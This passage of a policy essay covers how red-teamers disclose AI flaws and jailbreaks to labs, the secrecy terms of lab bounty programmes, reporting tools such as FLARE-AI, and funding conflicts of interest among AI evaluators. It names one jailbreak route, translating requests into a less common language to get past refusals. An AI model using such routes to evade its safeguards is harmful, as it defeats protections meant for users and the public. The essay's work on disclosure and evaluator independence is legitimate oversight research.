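Disclosure programmes developed around security breaches, but many AI flaws involve harmful content. Of the 11 policies in Piao and colleagues' sample that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents they examined, but just 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems through their disclosure programmes. A tester with evidence of bias may therefore have no agreed waiting period before publishing, and the company may have no obligation to reply.

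Transluce, one of the groups that assess OpenAI's models from inside, sets sensible rules in its August 2026 disclosure policy. For security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, it generally gives developers of public systems no more than 60 days' notice, which can be extended by agreement if they are trying to fix the problem. For most flaws in a model's behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give any notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public more than a warning that lets people choose a safer product.

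### The 2025 proposal

In 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that reporting was still largely ad hoc and that AI needed its own version of coordinated disclosure, extending beyond security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors, developed the idea. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the March paper's main proposals: a standard report, disclosure programmes that accept flaws of every kind, and a central body that passes reports to everyone affected.

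Suppose people ask a chatbot called Larkspur to alphabetize 30 names, and it sometimes leaves out names that contain an apostrophe, such as O'Brien and D'Souza, without telling the user. The fields below show how a standard report would describe this invented, harmless flaw. They combine the 2025 proposal with the FLARE-AI form that grew out of it.

| Field | What the tester writes | What the lab can do with it |
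|---|---|---|
| **System** | Larkspur 2.1, free website version, used from Ireland | Test the right version, since the app may run another |
| **Time** | 14 November 2026, 10:20 to 11:05, with the session number | Find the conversations in its logs |
| **Type** | No known harm so far; no use to an attacker; no child abuse material | Send the report to the right team |
| **Description** | Leaves names with apostrophes out of sorted lists | Understand the problem without running anything |
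| **Steps** | Paste the attached list of invented names and ask for alphabetical order | Reproduce the problem |
| **Frequency** | Names missing in 26 of 200 attempts, and in none of 200 with the apostrophes removed | Judge how common it is and what triggers it |
| **Policy broken** | The lab's promise that Larkspur will say when an answer is incomplete | See why this is a flaw and not a matter of taste |
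| **Impact** | A school register could omit a child | Decide how urgent it is |
| **Other systems** | One rival chatbot does the same | Warn the rival, or ask someone else to |
| **Publication plan** | 12 February 2027, 90 days after the report | Plan the fix around a known date |

The frequency field matters most for AI. With 26 failures in 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between 9% and 18%. If an engineer then tries ten lists and sees no missing names, that proves little, because it would happen about one time in four even if nothing had changed. Repeating all 200 attempts would be a much better test.

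The report also helps to protect the tester by giving her dated evidence of what she told the lab and when she planned to publish. But a tester who wants to stay anonymous should leave out the session number, because the lab can use it to identify her account. Even without it, a lab could probably find her by searching its logs for 200 lists of the same invented names.

Longpre and Appel's second proposal is for labs to replace the bare email address with a system that lets testers report anonymously and keep talking to the lab while it works on the flaw. The lab would also publish rules for testers, backed by a legal safe harbor.

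The third proposal is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send reports to the affected developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and help handle requests for more time. This could greatly reduce pressure on testers, because a student would no longer have to refuse, on her own, a powerful company's third request for an extension. Most of the center's money and staff would need to come from outside the labs, or the labs could put the same pressure on the center. It would also hold reports of unfixed flaws, which criminals would want to steal.

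### What exists now

The clearest successor is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website released in July 2026. It requires six fields and offers up to 30. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the user to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, since sending the evidence could itself be a crime. For anything else, the user can download the finished report or choose who should receive it. By default the site doesn't store reports, so a breach would expose much less.

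FLARE-AI could save testers a lot of work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two forms, from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to.

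The site was still a demonstration at launch and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this doesn't commit those companies to act on the reports they receive. Nobody has yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI's most useful connection is probably to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws for decades. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. For security flaws, that is close to the coordinating body that the 2025 paper called for. A tester who finds that a chatbot marks down women's job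 applications may still have no comparable place to report it, because the center's own form is for vulnerabilities.

Organisers at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference tried using an independent panel to settle disputes over flaw reports, which participants submitted with statistical evidence. In Anthropic's public security bounty, the company itself decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists.

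### Programmes that buy silence

A disclosure programme can silence red-teamers if the lab controls when the waiting period ends. The table compares the terms of four programmes. OpenAI may have changed its security rules since 2024.

| Programme | What testers keep secret | When they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI security bounty** (2024) | Details of the flaw | When OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days |
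| **OpenAI biological jailbreak bounty** (2026) | Whatever the non-disclosure agreement covers | No date in the public announcement |
| **Anthropic security bounty** (2026) | The flaw's existence as well as its details | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| **Anthropic jailbreak bounty** | Jailbreaks, including fixed ones, and details of the safeguards and models | With Anthropic's express consent |

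OpenAI's security rules came closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the 90 days were a target for OpenAI and gave researchers no right to publish afterward. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only" that they coordinate the timing, but it also asks them to tell nobody until it has confirmed in writing, and sets no deadline for doing so. It also refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which have in the past allowed publication as a last resort after 180 days without a timeline from the company. A researcher would have to guess whether that exception overrides Anthropic's own wording.

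Anthropic is much stricter with other companies. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give other companies 30 days to deal with high-severity flaws that its models find, down from 90. The policy does not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. A lab that thinks 30 days is enough for a small software company should be able to promise its own testers a 90-day limit.

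A researcher who sets her own publication deadline takes a risk under both labs' security rules. Both labs deny legal protection to people who make threats, and a cautious lawyer might read "I will publish on 12 February" as a threat. She can reduce the risk by asking for nothing in return and offering to discuss the date. The labs could remove it by stating that a publication date is not a threat.

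The private jailbreak bounties restrict testers the most. OpenAI told applicants in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Secrecy about prompts and answers makes sense when the subject is biological weapons. It is harder to justify for every finding, since a tester's statement that she got past the safeguards in an afternoon would help customers and regulators far more than attackers. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. It can publish whatever they submit, but participants need permission to discuss their own jailbreaks, even after Anthropic has published them.

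Rewards for private reports make silence more attractive. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports the new maximum for exceptional security flaws. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. A graduate student who expects $50,000 from OpenAI for reporting a biological jailbreak privately, and nothing for publishing it, has a reason to stay silent even if no one threatens her.

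People who test jailbreaks without joining a lab's program usually have no assurance that they can keep their accounts, so they often have to accept secrecy to get permission to test. Labs can fairly reply that nobody has to join, and that private bounties in ordinary software security often impose similar secrecy. But labs could keep dangerous details secret and still let participants publish how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and whether the lab has fixed the problem. Participants should be free to publish this from a fixed date, without any effect on their reward. Until labs offer that, anyone who already has a finding should save a dated copy and ask whether the agreement covers earlier work before signing it.

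### How much to publish

Full publication, with the exact prompts and answers, should be the default when the details are of little use to an attacker. Anyone can then check the result, and other labs can test their own models. The apostrophe flaw meets this condition, as do most findings about bias and flattery. A jailbreak that the lab has fixed may meet it too, but only if somebody has tried variations on it, because a filter that stops one wording often misses others.

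Partial publication suits most working jailbreaks. The tester names the model and version, describes the harm, gives the success rate and withholds the prompts. For some flaws, though, even a description reveals most of the attack. If a tester writes that translating a request into a less common language gets past the refusals, anyone who reads this can do it. She could write instead that "a simple change to the request" works, but then the lab could dismiss her claim as vague and readers would have no way to check it.

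An independent expert could repeat a red-teamer's test and confirm the result without publishing the prompts. The red-teamer could also publish a cryptographic hash of her full report, a short string of characters computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but when she later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she hasn't changed the report. This proves that she had the evidence when she published the hash, but not that the evidence was sound, so the hash works best alongside the expert's check.

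Withholding some prompts also makes it easier to test the lab's fix. Transluce may withhold some of its attacks for this reason. If the lab blocks every published prompt but its model still fails on most of the withheld ones, the lab has not fixed the underlying weakness.

Reporting only to a government makes sense for a small number of flaws. Suppose a tester finds an easy way to make a downloadable model explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The lab cannot recall the copies, so there is no fix to wait for, and even a vague announcement might prompt people to look for the method. A government agency could also do much better than a student at warning the companies that make DNA to order.

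If a tester reports a flaw only to officials, they may do nothing, and the public would never know. The agency might also be a customer of the lab or want its country's AI industry to look good. Existing channels are not always suitable either. For example, the US cybersecurity agency's form is for security incidents and requires at least 18 answers. A tester who chooses this route should tell the agency when she intends to publish a short notice without technical details, and should delay the notice only if the agency explains how it is using the time.

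### A lab that never replies

Suppose the student reports her forgery jailbreak on 1 March and receives only an automatic acknowledgement. Piao and colleagues recount a similar case involving Boucher and colleagues, who told several companies that imperceptible changes to text encoding could fool their language models. They received little response, and most of the model providers made no fix at the time. Piao and colleagues also found no public channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the companies in their sample, though the figure for model providers was only 8%.

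The student should first assume that her message went to the wrong inbox, since labs often have several. After two weeks she could write to a different address, repeat her publication date and keep copies of both messages. After a month she could ask the CERT Coordination Center to contact the lab, which may answer an institution it already knows. If nobody has replied by 30 May, 90 days after her first report, she should be free to publish.

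If a lab does not respond to a red-teamer's report, its silence affects when she may publish more than how much she may publish. The lab's users did nothing wrong and are as exposed after the 90-day deadline as before it, so she should still leave out any prompts that work. She can also say that the lab did not respond, which will embarrass it more than another page of technical detail would.

Transluce reserves the right to give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives labs a reason to adopt such a policy and not retaliate, but a student has more to gain from reporting privately even to these developers, because the report is her best evidence of good faith.

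A rule that requires the lab's permission to publish fails when the lab never answers, because the student must then choose between keeping her legal protection and warning the public. Labs could solve this by adding one sentence to their policies: "If we have not agreed on a publication date with you within 90 days, you may publish without losing the protection of this policy."

### A flaw that one lab has fixed and another has not

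Suppose the translation trick also works on a second lab's chatbot, and the student reports it to both labs on the same day. The first lab fixes it in three weeks and agrees to let her publish. The second asks for six months. If she publishes about the first lab's model, attackers will try the trick on the second lab's chatbot within hours.

She should wait, but not for six months. Giving both labs the same 90-day deadline at the start avoids most of the problem, because neither can complain that the other's speed surprised it. If she had discovered the second lab's weakness a month later, it would be reasonable to start that lab's 90 days then. The first lab's quick fix is decent evidence that a fix is possible, though the second lab's system may be different enough to need longer. A short extension is reasonable if the second lab can show progress or offers a temporary measure, such as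 refusing forgery requests in the affected languages. On the final date, she can publish the success rates for both models and withhold the prompts that still work on the second.

Confidentiality terms could stop a red-teamer from warning other labs that a flaw also affects their models. In its public security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. The published terms of its private jailbreak programme include no such promise. A researcher who found a universal biological jailbreak in that programme, and realised that it also worked on OpenAI's model, would need Anthropic's permission before telling OpenAI.

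Anthropic would probably give permission, and it could warn OpenAI itself. But in their FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them. Participants should have a standing right to tell any affected developer in confidence, or to ask a body such as the CERT Coordination Center to do it. This would not reveal the jailbreak to the public, and the finder would not need a lab's permission to protect a competitor's users.

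## Funding that does not depend on the lab

An evaluator may soften its report because the lab's money pays its staff, even if the lab makes no threats, promises not to sue, leaves the evaluator's accounts open and agrees to a publication date. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement, even if it never does. The problem mostly affects contracted and embedded evaluators. A student testing a model on a $20 subscription has no lab funding to lose, though she may hope to work at the lab.

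### How a tie to a lab changes a report

Wording and emphasis leave the most room for bias. Suppose an evaluator gets past a model's safeguards in 12 of 60 attempts. The evaluator could truthfully write "the safeguards failed one time in five" or "the safeguards stopped most attacks." Someone who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to prefer the second version, and may sincerely think it is fairer.

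Direct fees can also bias a field without changing any evaluator's behaviour. Even if all evaluators write what they believe, some will be more generous to labs than others. If labs renew the generous evaluators' contracts slightly more often, then after a few years most of the evaluators still in business will be generous.

Free model credits can make an evaluator dependent on a lab even though no money changes hands. Running an AI agent through long tasks is expensive, and an evaluator that has planned its research around free use can't easily replace it. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that labs charge for). Credits also influence which models evaluators study, so a lab may get less scrutiny by giving none away.

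Foundation grants can also create a conflict of interest if the donor owns part of a lab. A damning report just before the lab sells shares would cost that donor money, and the evaluator knows it. Donors can also create the opposite pressure. Many give because they fear that advanced AI will be catastrophic, so an evaluator may suspect that reassuring results will interest them less. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, since one donor's shares may affect one report while another donor's fears affect a different one.

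Of the ties between evaluators and labs, job prospects are the hardest to remove by changing who pays. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explained in a post on its funding that METR has to compete with frontier labs for the people it hires. So for many evaluators, the best-paid next job is at a company they have tested. A large grant protects the organisation's budget, but the person drafting the report still has to consider her own career.

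### A $5 million evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $5 million and gets 60% of it, or $3 million, from one lab. Its directors think a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that funding from 10% to 30%. The added expected loss is 20% of $3 million, or $600,000, which gives the directors a reason to soften the report even though the lab has said nothing.

Now suppose that five labs supply the same $3 million in equal shares. If the other four don't react, a harsh report on one lab puts only that lab's $600,000 at risk, and the expected loss falls to $120,000. If each of the other four became 5 percentage points less likely to renew, because labs would rather not hire a harsh evaluator, the expected loss would double to $240,000.

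In a third arrangement, the five labs pay into a shared pool, and an outside body decides which evaluator tests which lab. A criticised lab therefore has no contract with the evaluator to cancel. If the outside body ignores the lab's complaints, the evaluator's expected loss is zero, but if lobbying could raise the chance of losing the pool's money by even 2 percentage points, the expected loss would be $60,000.

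The lab can still deny the evaluator access to its models. A fifth of the pool's payments, again $600,000, is for work on those models. If a harsh report makes the lab 20 percentage points more likely to deny access next year, and the pool pays only for work the evaluator can carry out, the evaluator's expected loss is back to $120,000.

| Arrangement | Money at risk | Added chance of losing it | Expected loss |
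|---|---|---|---|
| **One lab pays 60%** | $3,000,000 | 20 points | $600,000 |
| **Five labs pay 12% each** | $600,000 | 20 points | $120,000 |
| **Shared pool, access guaranteed** | $3,000,000 | None | $0 |
| **Shared pool, lab can refuse access** | $600,000 | 20 points | $120,000 |

These figures understate the pressure from a single dominant funder. An evaluator can survive losing $600,000, but it would probably close if it lost $3 million out of $5 million. The figures also understate the value of access, because an evaluator that can't test the newest models gradually loses the expertise that its other funders are paying for.

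An evaluator can also lose donor funding by softening a report. Suppose the remaining $2 million comes from donors who would be 5 percentage points more likely to leave if the evaluator did so. The expected loss is $100,000, which nearly offsets the financial pressure from one of five labs but only a sixth of the pressure from a dominant lab. This loss also depends on donors finding out, which is difficult when the softening is only a matter of gentler wording.

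The pool could pay evaluators even if a lab refused to admit them, and publish the refusal. The evaluators would not lose money, but they would still lose the work. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, and it still got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To prevent both losses, labs would have to be required to admit whichever evaluator the pool assigned.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

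The best evidence that changing who pays auditors can change what they report comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid.

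This system's rules already allowed the regulator to decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports, and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants could reportedly buy one for as little as $200 to $300, which often would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

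The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system. It had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment.** A pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, though a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000.
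- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to do this. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

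Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new system, which assigned them to plants, than under the old one, in which plants hired them. The same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed, which is probably the most useful finding for AI, where arguments about evaluators tend to become arguments about whether particular people are trustworthy.

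### What carries over to AI

The experiment does not show that central payment would have worked alone, because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package and say they can't separate the effects experimentally. They also argue that the rules depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, a plant could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it, and without back-checks the plant could bribe the auditor.

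Back-checks are much easier for pollution than for AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney and compare numbers. A second AI evaluator could repeat a sample of jailbreak attempts, if the lab kept the old model version available. But when an evaluator judges that a lab's safety argument is weak, another expert can only make a judgement of their own. An evaluator paid for agreeing with other evaluators might learn to avoid unusual conclusions.

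The plants also had to let auditors in, because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, at least in principle. Most labs face no comparable penalty for turning an evaluator away. Random assignment was also practical in Gujarat because dozens of certified audit firms did fairly standard work. If only three organisations can run a particular test, choosing among them at random is not much of a safeguard, and a lab might reasonably object to one that had just worked for its main rival.

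AI evaluators' reports may contain less bias to begin with. Some Gujarat auditors apparently invented readings for reports that few people would examine, whereas METR and Apollo publish under their own names for readers who would be eager to find their mistakes. According to the study, its findings may not apply to other sectors, and it would be unreasonable to expect an 80% reduction in whatever bias AI reports contain.

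Credit ratings are a closer comparison in one respect, because they also involve judgement. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with the example of the $5 million evaluator, whose incentive to be gentle grows with the size of the client.

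The same paper also cites research by Griffin and Tang on complex debt products at a single rating agency. The team that monitored the ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator could cheaply set up a similar separation by having one person negotiate contracts with the lab and keeping that person away from the findings.

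### Who could pay instead

Philanthropy already pays for much of the independent work, but the money comes from few sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that labs publish about their models. The labs did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The few outside evaluators got their funding from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some had received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

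An evaluator that gets most of its money from one foundation has a similar problem to one that gets most of it from a lab, though a foundation is less likely to care whether a particular model looks safe. The sums can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, the research group received $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. A foundation can protect an evaluator well by committing money for several years and giving up any say over results. With one-year grants, the evaluator has to think about what the foundation would like to hear each time it seeks renewal.

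The length of funding also affects the quality of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation in Africa, argues that grants for single projects can produce excellent evaluations but don't sustain a permanent team that follows models from one update to the next. It calls for both funding and access that last several years. An evaluator with three years of both could publish several reports before its next renewal, so no single report would be likely to decide the renewal.

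Governments can offer that stability more easily than most donors. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public evaluation institutes modelled on national standards laboratories and insulated by law from the companies they evaluate. A legislature could also give such an institute a right of entry, which no foundation can buy. But the government would appoint the institute's director, and a government that wants its AI industry to beat another country's has its own reason to dislike alarming findings.

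Under an industry levy, the labs pay but do not choose their evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. The labs belong to that forum, so collecting the money would have to be kept firmly separate from awarding it. Otherwise an evaluator that offended one lab might have to apply to a committee that includes that lab. A lab that dislikes the results could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund, which a compulsory levy based on revenue would prevent. At a rate of 0.1%, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million, enough for four evaluators of the size in the example.

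Pooling the money helps much less if each lab still picks its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since many people test public models without being invited, but the complaint is fair for most work that needs a lab's cooperation. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators as well as fund them, and its power over accreditation would give labs a strong reason to try to influence it.

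Insurers are attractive funders because they lose money when an assessment is too optimistic. An insurer that covers damage done by an AI agent wants to know how often the agent goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers help fund checks on the quality of audits, and ask governments to settle which AI risks policies may exclude. But insurers care about losses they might have to pay, so they have little reason to fund research on subtle political bias, which seldom leads to a claim, or on a catastrophe far larger than the policy's limit. They may also keep the reports they fund private. And an insurer competing for a lab's business may prefer a lenient assessor in the short term, before claims come in.

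Labs can also keep paying evaluators directly, with safeguards. This arrangement is the easiest to expand, and lawmakers have started to build on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The company hires the auditor, as in Gujarat's mandatory audit system before the experiment.

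Several safeguards would make fees less dangerous. The lab could pay in advance, so it can't withhold money after reading a draft. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed to a version of this with New York's attorney general. The contract could run for several years and bar the lab from ending it over a finding. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms to stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing in either direction. They want a supervisory body that can revoke auditors' accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would audit the auditors under the White House's AI accord. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

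None of the five models suits every kind of work. A compulsory levy with assigned evaluators is the best of the five for routine tests that several organisations can do. Philanthropy is better suited to odd or unwelcome questions, such as whether the routine tests measure anything useful, because no committee of labs or ministers has to approve the research. Evaluators could also combine funding sources, provided they could survive losing any one of them.

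### What METR, Apollo and Transluce accept

Evaluators that work inside the same labs have different funding policies. METR gets most of its funding from donations and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include foundations, pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to its *Why donate?* page, METR refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

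Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops something better (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

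In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose and can take money from investors. Its published norms rule out investment from the labs it evaluates. They don't mention investors that own shares in those labs, such as a venture capital fund that has backed both Apollo and a lab it evaluates.

Transluce is less restrictive about funding than METR. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits funding from labs and their employees, as long as the funder gets no editorial control. Transluce reports that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the labs themselves and, as of the policy's last update, had done no paid evaluations.

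| | Fees from labs | Free model credits | Gifts from lab employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Does not take them | Accepts them, in significant amounts | Refuses them |
| **Apollo** | Asks for a market rate | Not mentioned in its published norms | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| **Transluce** | Permits them, with disclosure | Permits them, with disclosure | Accepts them; 38% of 2025 revenue |

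Transluce, which is currently working at OpenAI, received about five times as much in donations in 2025 from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own employees. Those donors can't cancel a contract, and there is no sign that they want anything in return. But many lab employees hold shares in their employer, so their ability to give next year may depend partly on how well the company does. Readers can take this into account only because Transluce published the percentages, which most organisations don't do.

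METR has the strictest funding policy of the three, but it still depends on labs for access and free tokens, and it has to persuade donors to pay for work that Apollo can charge for. Apollo's policy is riskier if one lab provides most of its income, and quite reasonable if the income is spread across many labs. If Apollo published a breakdown like Transluce's, showing its largest client's share, readers could see which is the case.

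Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, formed AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to set standards for audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI's largest contribution to the question of independent funding so far is the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which treats new ways of paying auditors as urgent. The co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would be subject to the new rules they are helping to write.

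### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, is the closest thing to a common rulebook. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete and attach to a report. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises its subjects as access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest).

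Four of its requirements concern money and careers. The lab under evaluation must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. It must also disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor.

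The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticized both the Forum and its standard, AEF-1. His first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced the ties between labs, the charities that wealthy AI investors fund, and the Forum's members. He asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026) that the standard is full of loopholes.

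Bak-Coleman invents a man called Andy who leaves a lab, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from a charity. Their father founded the charity, and Andy and his sister once asked him to invest in the lab. During the evaluation, Andy's sister offers him a job at the lab at four times his salary. Andy writes a favorable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

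AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest reader would surely conclude that it covers Andy. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who saw the full details would trust the assessment materially less, and Andy fails it badly. But people are poor judges of their own conflicts, which is the main reason for having a checklist. If the checklist has no item about job offers, an evaluator can complete it truthfully without disclosing one.

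### Former employers and job talks

The employment question in AEF-1 covers only people who work for the lab at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last month can answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not include his recent employment. Bak-Coleman also names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to its GPT-4o system card and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

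Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding. A former employee may be too kind to old colleagues, too harsh after an unhappy exit, or may simply know where to look. Evaluators usually defend themselves by saying that the field is small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials argue the research community has always been close-knit and people from frontier labs are well suited to the job. This is a good reason not to ban former employees from evaluations, but it doesn't justify leaving their previous jobs undisclosed, since disclosure takes only one line.

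Job talks are more serious, because the lab still gets to decide whether to offer the job. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was, correctly, "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks is a link to METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. Disclosing the talks is much better than hiding them, but readers still can't tell which sentences the evaluator would have written differently without the prospect of a job. Evaluators should tell their managers when talks begin and stop working on any assessment of that lab.

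METR has faced a similar question about family ties. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. This answers part of the criticism, but board appointments take time to arrange, so it would be more useful to know when discussions began than when he joined.

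### Competitors and donors

AEF-1 bars the lab under evaluation from financially controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the lab's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could in theory control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. In Bak-Coleman's real but milder example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment go ahead. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

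A rival's stake in an evaluator would tend to make its reports harsher, which gives the criticised lab an easy way to discredit even an accurate finding and a principled-sounding excuse to drop the evaluator. US heart associations sensibly allow experts with ties to a competing drug company to join the discussion when writing treatment guidelines, but not to vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator partly owned by a rival could similarly run tests and leave the conclusions to others. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than AEF-1 by opposing ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though a small shareholding might still pass.

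Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects the reply that some wealthy donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. A donor who has given the shares away no longer gets richer when the lab does. But if the charity still owns them, it has more to give when the lab's value rises, and the evaluators it supports can expect larger grants. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds outside AI would remove this conflict.

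An evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its budget to declare stakes in the labs it evaluates. It can't force donors to answer, and some may not know what their investment funds hold, but it could publish the answers along with any refusals. This would take little effort and would save critics from having to trace the connections themselves.

Bak-Coleman's essays show that the people who fund, run and staff these organisations overlap with the industry. He rightly argues that public trust depends on how independent the organisations look as well as on how they behave. But he gives less evidence that these ties affect evaluators' work, and he cites no report that an evaluator watered down. Several of his examples also come from evaluators' own disclosures. If critics mainly use disclosures to attack evaluators, organisations that disclose less will look better, so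 critics should give some credit to those that disclose more.

### The lab still controls access

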